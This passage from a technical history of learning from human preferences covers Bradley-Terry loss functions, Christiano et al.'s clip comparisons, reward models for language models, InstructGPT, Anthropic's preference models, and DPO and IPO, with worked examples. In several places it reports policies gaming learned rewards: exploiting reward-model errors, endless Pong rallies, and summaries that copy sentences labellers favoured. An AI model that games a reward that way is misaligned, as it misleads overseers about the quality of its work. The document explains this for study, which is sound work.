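The computer started with a range of possible policies and narrowed it with each answer. It asked about clips on which the remaining policies disagreed, or clips for which the answer was likely to change its estimate of the policy most. This could be much more efficient than asking at random. But all the answers came from a program that was given the target policy and used the same formula, so the experiments couldn't show whether people choose this way. Wirth and colleagues add that a sensible distance between two behaviours is hard to define for many tasks.

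Fürnkranz and colleagues learned a preference relation between actions. The computer simulates each action several times from a given situation, following the current policy afterwards. If one action leads to clearly better results than another, that pair becomes a training example. Label ranking then orders the actions, using one classifier for each pair.

An older method could use a situation only if one action was clearly better than all the others. In a pole-balancing task with nine actions, that was true of 27% of situations, whereas at least one pair of actions clearly differed in 78%. The newer method can also leave two outcomes unranked. In the cancer problem, survival counted as better than death. Between two surviving patients, one treatment counted as better only if it did at least as well on both side effects and tumour size. The learned policy chose one of four doses each month,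 and on 200 simulated patients it had a lower death rate than any fixed dose or random dosing.

But each comparison gives information about only two actions in one situation. Wirth and Fürnkranz noted in a 2013 survey, also called *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that the method therefore needs a great many evaluations.

In papers from 2011 to 2014, Riad Akrour and colleagues learned a utility function from a person's comparisons. The person watched a robot's whole attempt and compared it with the best one so far. As Wirth and Fürnkranz describe the method, the computer grouped similar sensor and motor readings and described each attempt by how much of it fell into each group. The utility function scored an attempt as a weighted sum of these amounts. Each comparison required the preferred attempt to score at least 1 point more than the other, with a penalty for falling short. The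 computer then made random changes to the policy and kept those that raised the score, which included a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. The robot demonstrated the resulting policy, and the cycle repeated.

### Competing formulas for the same choice

Methods that learn a utility function need a rule connecting the difference between two scores to a person's choice. Wirth and colleagues list seven. If d is the score of the preferred behaviour minus the score of the other, Akrour's requirement corresponds to the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d). A second loss is piecewise linear, equal to −d when the scores are in the right order and −2d when they are in the wrong order. Two others are the negative logarithm of a probability, one using the normal curve and the other the logistic function.

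The table compares these four losses. In the first two columns, A and C have strengths of 4 and 1, so their scores differ by 1.386. In the last column, a behaviour beats one that is 1,000 times as strong. The normal curve is Φ(d/√2).

| Loss | A beats C | C beats A | 1,000-to-1 upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0 | 2.39 | 7.91 |
| Piecewise linear | −1.39 | 2.77 | 13.82 |
| Normal curve | 0.18 | 1.81 | 14.47 |
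| Logistic function | 0.22 | 1.61 | 6.91 |

The hinge loss is zero once the gap reaches 1, so it does not estimate how often the better behaviour would win. The piecewise linear loss keeps falling as a correct gap widens, so the method has to limit the weights. One extreme upset can outweigh dozens of ordinary results with the normal curve.

The remaining three rules handle mistakes differently. One checks only whether the scores are in the right order. Akrour and colleagues' later rule treats answers as fully reliable once the gap between scores passes a threshold, and averages over possible thresholds. The last, from Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann's *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a weight of (n − 1)/n to having the right order and 1/n to the logistic function, where n is the number of comparisons. Getting one more comparison right therefore always matters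 more than widening the gaps.

Researchers in this field were using the logistic function by 2016, although Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann cited no source where they introduced it. The 2017 survey calls it a "sigmoid", a general name for S-shaped curves, and cites none of Bradley, Terry, Luce or Thurstone.

Most of these methods had been tried only on small problems, where a program generated the preferences from a known reward. According to the survey, typical methods needed 5 to 40 preferences to solve such problems. In one exception, a real robot arm learned from people's own judgments how to hand them a bottle while they were sitting, walking or running.

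### Three processes running at once

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, brought this approach to deep neural networks. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a simulated world or a game, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips of this behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or answers "can't tell".
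3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and its updated rewards go back to the first process.

The reward model gives a reward to every step, but the person judges a whole clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore added up the rewards in each clip and put the totals, R_1 and R_2, into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = e^(R_1) / (e^(R_1) + e^(R_2))

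Adding rewards multiplies strengths. If two steps of clip 1 have a reward of 0.693 each and the others have none, the clip's strength is e^0.693 × e^0.693 ≈ 2 × 2 = 4. If clip 2's rewards add up to zero, its strength is 1, and the person should prefer clip 1 with probability 4/5.

The loss is cross-entropy, as in RankNet. A tie has a target of 1/2, and the system discards "can't tell" answers. If the person chooses clip 1, the loss pushes the reward of every step in that clip up by the same amount, and the reward of every step in clip 2 down. One answer can't show which moment mattered, but over many comparisons, the steps that tend to appear in preferred clips end up with higher rewards. Adding up the rewards also assumes that the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

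The two clips generally start from different situations, so a person might prefer one because it began in a better position. Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could deal with this, but Christiano and colleagues reported that theirs could. They told the people comparing Atari clips to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the game had reached that point. Their results suggest that the problem was manageable in these tasks, but they didn't measure how much the different starting situations affected people's answers.

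They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged the results. To choose which pairs of behaviours to have compared, they drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and selected those on which the three models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Allowing for random answers

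Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person chooses the worse clip falls towards zero as the gap between the clips' scores grows. This fits mistakes people make because two clips are hard to tell apart, but not mistakes they make by pressing the wrong key or losing attention, which can happen however obvious the right answer is.

Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of those go to each clip, so the probability becomes

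corrected P = 0.9 × P + 0.05

A probability of 0.80 becomes 0.77, and 0.999 becomes 0.949. The result always stays between 0.05 and 0.95.

Suppose one clip is 1,000 times as strong as the other and a person picks the weaker one by mistake. The ordinary loss is 6.9 and its slope is 0.999, so this one mistake pulls the two scores together almost as hard as any answer can. The correction reduces the loss to 3.0 and the slope to 0.018. A more believable upset, such as C beating A, still has most of its effect, with the slope falling only from 0.80 to 0.63.

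Without the correction, frequent slips would also make large differences look small. If 10% of answers are random, the stronger clip in this example wins 94.9% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model would then estimate that the clip is about 19 times as strong as the other, instead of 1,000 times.

Christiano and colleagues reported that the correction helped in early experiments. But when they later removed parts of the system one at a time, they didn't test removing the correction, so it is unclear how much it contributed. They also assumed the 10% figure rather than estimating it from the answers.

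### Why the rewards had to be normalised

As with any Bradley-Terry scores, comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, but that level can matter for reinforcement learning. If an attempt can end early, a bonus for every step encourages the policy to keep going, and a penalty encourages it to stop. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to average zero. They also removed early endings, though their reason was that an ending could give the policy a hint about the task.

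Christiano and colleagues also fixed the standard deviation of the rewards, at 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy collects the most reward, but it does change the size of the learning steps and how much the reward counts against a bonus for trying varied actions. With a fixed spread, they could keep the settings that already worked for the games' real rewards. After this rescaling, the difference between two clips' rewards no longer gives the odds that a person would prefer one of them, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends on the spread. Doubling every score, for example, turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1.

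### Simulated robots, Atari games and a backflip

In the main experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid each task's true reward from the learner and used it only to measure the results. Paid contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then typically spent 3 to 5 seconds on each comparison. As a baseline, a program answered other sets of questions perfectly by looking up the true reward.

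On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the results were slightly better than with the true reward, possibly because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. They did better than the program's on a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

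Each result with human answers came from a single run, while the others were averages of five, so some of these differences may be due to chance. One of the paper's authors gave the answers for two of the eight tasks.

The seven Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons for each game, and the results varied widely:

| Game | Result compared with learning from the game's real score |
|---|---|
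| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close with 3,300 of the program's answers |
| Seaquest | Came close with the program's answers, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Came close with the program's answers, but failed to pass the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot, but never caught up |
| Enduro | Did better with human answers |

Training on Qbert may have failed because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, a policy that acts at random rarely overtakes other cars, so it seldom earns points. People rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking, which gave it something to learn from. On most games, training with human answers worked about as well as training with the program's answers or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer of the program's answers.

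Christiano and colleagues then taught behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made all these comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching them.

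Collecting comparisons throughout training was important. When the reward model was trained only on comparisons made at the start, the policy moved on to behaviour that those comparisons did not cover and exploited the reward model's errors. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

### Comparisons against numerical scores

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether the reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores. In one version, the program compared two clips. In the other, it gave each clip's true total reward, which the reward model learned to predict.

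On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which makes exact numbers hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had limited each reward to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better. The model mostly had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative.

This test shows that comparisons can be easier for a neural network to learn from than scores, but no person gave any scores in it, so it doesn't show whether people compare more consistently than they score.

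Clips also worked better than single frames on the robot tasks. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length beyond which judging time increased in proportion to clip length.

### What the paper borrowed and what was new

Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper for the formula, which makes that paper a documented source for the method and not just an earlier appearance of the same mathematics. They also describe the formula as a special case of the Luce-Shepard choice rule and compare it with Elo's chess ratings. They do not cite Zermelo, Thurstone or RankNet.

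"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" took its overall method from earlier work on preferences in reinforcement learning. By its own account, it followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, who had also learned a score from comparisons and then looked for a policy to maximise it. Its way of asking people about short clips closely followed that of Wilson and colleagues. It cited the 2016 paper by Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann only in a list of related work, not for the logistic function.

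Their main contribution was scale. Akrour and colleagues had worked with up to four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and features chosen by hand. Christiano and colleagues used robot tasks with dozens of degrees of freedom, and their reward model for the Atari games worked directly from screen images. By having people compare short clips instead of whole attempts, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times as much human time. They estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in one Atari run. Since the two costs were already similar, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons much further.

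## Reward models for language models, 2019 to 2022

In 2019 a group at OpenAI that again included Paul Christiano moved the method from video clips to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) argued that people need language to explain complicated goals to a machine, so rewards learned only in games and simulations would not be enough. Text also had a practical advantage, because language models had already learned a lot from ordinary writing and a reward model could start from one of them. Over the next three years, researchers asked people first to pick the best of four texts, then to pick the better of two, and then to give whole rankings, and they changed the loss each time.

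### A language model with one number as output

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it calculates a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Its last layer turns that list into a probability for every token that could come next. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, each list had 1,280 numbers and the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens.

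The reward model was the language model with its last layer replaced by a weighted sum of that layer's 1,280 inputs, so it produced one number, the reward, instead of 50,257. The weights in this sum started at random, and the rest of the network started with the language model's trained weights.

Suppose that for one pair of answers, the reward model gives 1.0 to the answer a person preferred and 0.3 to the one the person rejected. The difference is 0.7, so

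P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)) = 0.67

loss = −ln 0.67 = 0.40

Raising the preferred answer's reward lowers the loss at a rate of 0.33, and raising the rejected answer's reward increases it at the same rate. As in RankNet, backpropagation turns these slopes into small changes in the network's weights. If those changes move the rewards to 1.1 and 0.2, the probability becomes 0.71 and the loss 0.34.

### The best of four

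Ziegler and colleagues didn't use pairs. Their labellers saw four possible texts and picked the best, which made better use of the time spent reading the request. If b is the chosen text, the loss for one choice is

loss = −ln( e^(r_b) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)) )

The paper prints this loss without the minus sign, which must be a slip, since minimising that version would lower the chosen text's reward. The fraction is Luce's formula for choosing one option from several, with e^r as each option's strength. If A, B, C and D have strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, a labeller picks A with probability 4/8, and the loss when A is picked is 0.69. Treating the choice as three separate wins for A would instead give a probability of 2/3 × 4/5 × 4/5, or 0.43.

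Luce's formula has the red bus and blue bus problem here too. All four texts usually came from the same language model, and Ziegler and colleagues note that similar texts played a large part in their training data. If two of the four are nearly identical, people who like that kind of text divide their choices between them.

Five thousand choices were enough to train a model to continue a passage cheerfully or with vivid description. Labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training a model to summarise took 60,000 choices, and its summaries were worse than labellers' choices suggested. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they also preferred the first three sentences of the post to the human-written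 summaries 97% of the time, and to the model's summaries 55% of the time.

Copied sentences are usually accurate and easy for a labeller in a hurry to check. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted. Maximum likelihood can't correct this, because it estimates the preferences of whoever made the choices. The choices were also noisy. Two of the researchers picked the same text out of four only about 60% of the time, and two hired labellers did so less than half the time. The team had earlier tried ratings from 1 to 10, but labellers' standards drifted as the model's writing changed.

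### Training the policy with a KL penalty

Once the reward model is ready, a copy of the language model becomes the policy. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the tokens in the policy's better-than-expected answers more probable, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. Ziegler and colleagues ran this process for 2 million answers, so people never judged the great majority of them.

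PPO maximises the reward minus a penalty:

R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability of the answer under the policy, ρ is its probability under the original language model, and β scales the penalty. If an answer is four times as probable under the policy as under the original model, the penalty is β × 1.386. The average of ln(π / ρ) over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, which gives the penalty its name.

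With this penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues also give:

π is proportional to ρ × e^(r/β)

Suppose the only possible answers are A, B and C, with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and the original model finds them equally probable. The best policy then depends on β:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 |
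| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

When β is 1, the policy picks answers exactly as Luce's chooser would. A smaller β pushes it towards always giving the answer with the highest reward. The policy also depends on the original model's probabilities. If the original model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the best policy at β = 1 would give them 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, so A would be the least likely answer despite having the highest reward.

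The penalty keeps the policy's text close to the kind the reward model was trained on. In a test with an automatic reward for positive text, a policy without the penalty wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". On another occasion, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward turns a strength of 4 into 1/4, so the worst text received the highest reward. The policy still wrote fluent sentences, but they were sexually explicit whatever the starting passage, because the instructions had told labellers to rate such text very low. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

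Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, because the constant cancels. Doubling every reward does change it, and has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the rewards so that the original model's answers had a mean reward of 0 and a variance of 1. The mean mattered in their system because they gave a flat reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place, which works as a penalty only if ordinary rewards are near zero.

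### Pairs of summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to asking labellers to choose the better of two summaries. They trained the reward model to minimize the average pairwise loss over 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. To avoid repeating the copying problem, they trained the labellers closely and collected judgments in large batches between rounds of training. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

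The researchers shifted the rewards so that the human-written summaries had a mean reward of 0, but did not rescale them. A summary with a reward of 0.7 should therefore be preferred to a human-written summary of average reward 67% of the time.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, partly because its summaries were longer, but after an adjustment for length, labellers still preferred them about 65% of the time. The reward model gave more weight to length than people did. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time, whereas other people preferred it 76% of the time.

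Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far a policy can be trained towards high reward. They trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, each with a different β, and had labellers compare the results with the human-written summaries. A little training improved the summaries, but with more, the win rate predicted from the rewards kept rising while the actual win rate fell. The reward model had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries and the policy had moved outside it, so the Bradley-Terry formula need not be at fault.

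One can also use a reward model without training a policy on it. The best system in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's paper on answering questions with a web browser, wrote several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. This method uses only the order of the rewards, so their level and spread don't matter.

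### Rankings of four to nine answers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The loss for one ranking is the average of the pairwise losses:

loss = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × sum over all pairs of ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_higher − r_lower))) )

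The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 requests, which gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs if no answers were tied. Dividing each ranking's loss by its number of pairs keeps long rankings from dominating, a problem Cao and colleagues had criticized in RankNet.

At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, as if they were unrelated. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the training pairs too closely and doing worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the network was adjusting to the same text eight times. Processing all the pairs from a ranking in one step solved this. It was also much faster, because each answer went through the network only once.

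This loss differs from the negative log-likelihood under the Plackett-Luce model. Suppose a labeller ranks A, B and C in that order, and their Bradley-Terry strengths are 4, 2 and 1. The probabilities that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C are 2/3, 4/5 and 2/3, and the three losses add up to 1.03. The Plackett-Luce model gives the full order a probability of 4/7 × 2/3, for a loss of 0.97.

The pairwise loss treats each comparison as if the labeller had judged it separately. Separate judgments could be circular, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. In a ranking, once A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C, but the loss still counts that pair as a third piece of evidence. In this example, multiplying the pair probabilities for each of the six possible orders and adding the products gives only 0.82. The remaining 0.18 is the probability of the two circular results.

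With enough rankings, the pairwise loss still gives the right scores, because under the Plackett-Luce model every pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same strengths. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that the pairwise loss and the likelihood of the full rankings both lead to the true weights, but that with many rankings the full likelihood has the smaller variance. They assumed that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The second assumption amounts to training only the reward model's last layer. In their simulations with up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood also had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four.

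When all the answers are equally good, one can calculate the loss of precision exactly. This table gives the number of independent comparisons that would be as informative as one ranking:

| Answers ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Value with the pairwise loss | Value with the full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

So the pairwise loss needs only about 6% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same precision. Calculating margins of error as if the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine were independent would be a more serious mistake, because it would make them too narrow by a factor of about 1.8.

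The full likelihood is better than the pairwise loss only if labellers choose the best answer first, then the next best, and so on. If they pick out the worst answer first, each pair can still follow the Bradley-Terry model while the complete rankings don't follow Plackett-Luce. In that case the pairwise loss would still find the right scores, but the full likelihood might not.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. The reward model used to train it had 6 billion parameters, compared with InstructGPT's 175 billion, because training larger reward models could be unstable. To test whether reward models learned only the preferences of the people who supplied their data, Ouyang and colleagues trained them on data from four-fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest. These models predicted the new labellers'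 choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers in the training data. Two labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also proved a result relevant to over-optimization. They constructed a case with four actions in which a policy that takes the action with the highest estimated reward does badly on average, however many comparisons it has. This happens because the comparisons rarely cover some actions, whose estimated rewards can be far too high by chance. Lowering the estimates for these actions solves the problem, and they see the KL penalty as a practical way of doing something similar.

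### Rewards as Elo points

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe Anthropic's version, which used pairs. People chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which then counted as the loser. The data came in three parts:

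| Source of the replies | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| First models | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies, usually 16, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | none |

Bai and colleagues call the reward model a preference model and convert its scores into Elo points. On that scale, the rewards of 1.0 and 0.3 in the earlier example are 122 points apart. The same group had already given Elo scores to whole language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They fitted those scores to about 6,000 comparisons, using the same loss as for their preference model.

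A common scale lets researchers check the rewards against people's votes. Bai and colleagues had people compare successive versions of a policy, and found that the resulting Elo scores did not match the preference model's predictions. They also checked the formula on individual pairs. If the scores of two replies differ by 0.7, people should prefer the higher-scoring reply 67% of the time. Such predictions were very accurate for a model trained only on helpfulness data. When a model was trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, people preferred the higher-scoring reply slightly more often than it predicted.

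The predictions became less reliable at high scores, which are the scores a policy is trained to reach. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This test needs no new human judgments, but it can miss errors that both models share. To address the problem, the team collected new comparisons from the latest policies about once a week and retrained. Their KL penalty, with a β of 0.001, was so small that they thought it might be unnecessary.

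Bai and colleagues also remarked that there was "no good reason" to use the preference model's score directly as the reward, other than following earlier work. In the Bradley-Terry model, differences between scores are log odds, but it doesn't follow that a policy should maximise the average score. Suppose one policy always scores 0, while another scores 1 nine times out of ten and −9 the tenth time. Both average 0, but the second would beat the first about 66% of the time, while giving a terrible answer to one request in ten. They suggested that punishing bad answers more heavily might work better.

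### The formula without its name

Christiano and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry in 2017, but the papers that built on their work don't name them. Ziegler and colleagues say they follow the 2017 paper in asking people to pick the best response, but they cite neither Bradley and Terry nor Luce, whose formula they use. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modelling to "learning to rank" and cite Liu's book on the subject, which connects their work to RankNet and search engines. Ouyang and colleagues refer to Stiennon and colleagues when they introduce their loss, but don't name the model. Bai and colleagues also take their approach from Stiennon and colleagues. They write out the logistic formula and use Elo scores throughout, but cite none of Bradley, Terry, Luce or Elo.

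These papers took the formula from earlier work rather than rediscovering it. Christiano co-wrote the first three, and he had already cited Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper in earlier work. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues restored the names, citing Bradley and Terry, Luce, and Plackett for the models behind InstructGPT's training. They also list the ListNet and ListMLE papers among earlier uses of maximum likelihood for the same purpose.

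## Training on comparisons without a reward model, from 2023

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF is often unstable, and it is slow because the policy has to keep generating new answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to fit the policy to the comparisons with a pairwise loss, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, works because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between rewards.

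### From the best policy back to the reward

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average value of

r − β × ln(π / ρ)

which is the reward minus the KL penalty, with π for the policy and ρ for the reference model as before. The best policy, π*, is

π* = ρ × e^(r/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of ρ × e^(r/β) over every possible answer to the request. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues had already given this formula without writing out Z, and Rafailov and colleagues trace it to earlier work that includes a 2007 paper on robot control.

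To see why no policy does better, solve the formula for the reward:

r = β × ln(π* / ρ) + β × ln Z

If we put this into the quantity that RLHF maximises, it becomes

β × ln Z − β × ln(π / π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The average of ln(π / π*) over the policy's answers is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. So the best policy is π*.

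Nobody can calculate π* this way for a language model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. But β × ln Z is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β × ln(π*_i / ρ_i) − β × ln(π*_j / ρ_j))))

In the earlier example with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and a β of 1, reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 led to a best policy of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Dividing each policy probability by its reference probability gives 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, which are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. We can therefore calculate the relative strengths from the two sets of probabilities without knowing Z.

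DPO puts the policy being trained in place of π* and adjusts it by maximum likelihood. For one comparison, the loss is

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−(β × ln(π_w / ρ_w) − β × ln(π_l / ρ_l)))) )

where w is the answer the person preferred and l is the one the person rejected. This is the usual pairwise loss, with β × ln(π / ρ) as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this choice of reward doesn't restrict the model. For any reward function, there is a policy whose implied rewards differ from it only by a constant for each request, which affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

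The factor Z^β also cancels for rankings, because every strength in the Plackett-Luce formula contains it. In the example, the order A, B, C has probability 2.5/4.375 × 1.25/1.875, or 0.38, the same as with strengths of 4, 2 and 1. The DPO loss for a full ranking is the negative logarithm of this probability.

### A case with two answers

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.20, and β is 1. The table shows the loss for four possible policies. The weight is 1 minus the probability that the policy implies for the observed choice, and it determines how strongly the comparison changes the policy.

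| Policy's probabilities (preferred, rejected) | Divided by the reference | Implied P | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.20, 0.10 | 2, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.20 |
| 0.05, 0.40 | 0.5, 2 | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.80 |
| 0.05, 0.025 | 0.5, 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.20 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the policy is a copy of the reference model and every comparison has a loss of 0.693. Raising the preferred answer's log probability lowers the loss at a rate of β times the weight, and raising the rejected answer's log probability increases the loss at the same rate. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight, the model could degenerate.

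In the last row, both answers are less likely than under the reference model, yet the loss is the same as in the second row. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that DPO doesn't require the preferred answer to become more likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared, which may be better or worse than either.

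In practice β is often about 0.1. Odds of 4 to 1 then require the preferred answer's ratio π/ρ to be about a million (4^10) times the rejected answer's. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes to each token can produce this difference. If both answers have 100 tokens, it is enough to make each token about 7% more probable in the preferred answer and 7% less probable in the rejected one.

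### How well DPO worked

Rafailov and colleagues first trained a version of GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively. An automatic classifier supplied both the preferences and the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained at a given distance from the reference model. Over 22 training runs, DPO gained the most reward at every distance. It did better than PPO trained on the true reward, which suggests that PPO's disadvantage came from the reinforcement learning and not from errors in a reward model.

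They then trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. PPO's results fell sharply when the model chose its words more randomly, while DPO's fell less. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

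When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. On the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they didn't.

The third test used Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO did about as well as writing 128 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, which is far too slow for ordinary use. The comparison with PPO was weaker here, because the only PPO model tested did no better than its base model at any setting tried. In addition, β was barely tuned in the summary test, and none of the models had more than 6 billion parameters. Still, the results showed that reinforcement learning wasn't essential for learning from comparisons.

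### When one answer always wins

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) objected that DPO still assumes that a single reward for each answer can replace preferences between pairs of answers. They were most concerned about preferences that are certain or nearly certain. If people always prefer A to C, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is infinite, as it was for Zermelo's players who lost every game. C's probability then falls to zero however large β is, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

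Maximum likelihood can give an infinite gap between A and C even when people sometimes prefer C. If A wins 80% of comparisons, it has a 51% chance of winning the first three, and fitting to only those three results gives an infinite gap.

RLHF has the same weakness in principle. Azar and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO have the same best policy whenever the best-fitting rewards are finite, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. But in practice, developers regularise the reward model, which discourages extreme values and keeps the gap between rewards finite. If the gap is 3 and β is 10, the best policy multiplies A's odds against C by only e^0.3, or about 1.35. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

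### A loss with a target gap

The problem comes from rewarding log odds. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to its log odds as raising it from 50% to 91%. Azar and colleagues proposed rewarding the probability itself, which can never exceed 1. An answer's reward is then its average chance of beating the answers it might be compared with. Each answer still gets one number, but the method no longer assumes that these numbers determine the result of every pair.

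They called this method identity preference optimisation, or IPO. It needs no reward model either. Its loss for one comparison, leaving out a constant factor, is

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

where h = ln(π_w / ρ_w) − ln(π_l / ρ_l)

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest when h equals 1/(2β). In the second row of the table above, h is 1.386 and β is 1, so the target is 0.5 and the IPO loss is 0.79, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy. Because h is above the target, IPO would move the trained policy back towards the reference model, while DPO would move it further away.

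If A and C start out equally likely and are the only two possible answers, the best policies give A these probabilities:

| How often A beats C | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
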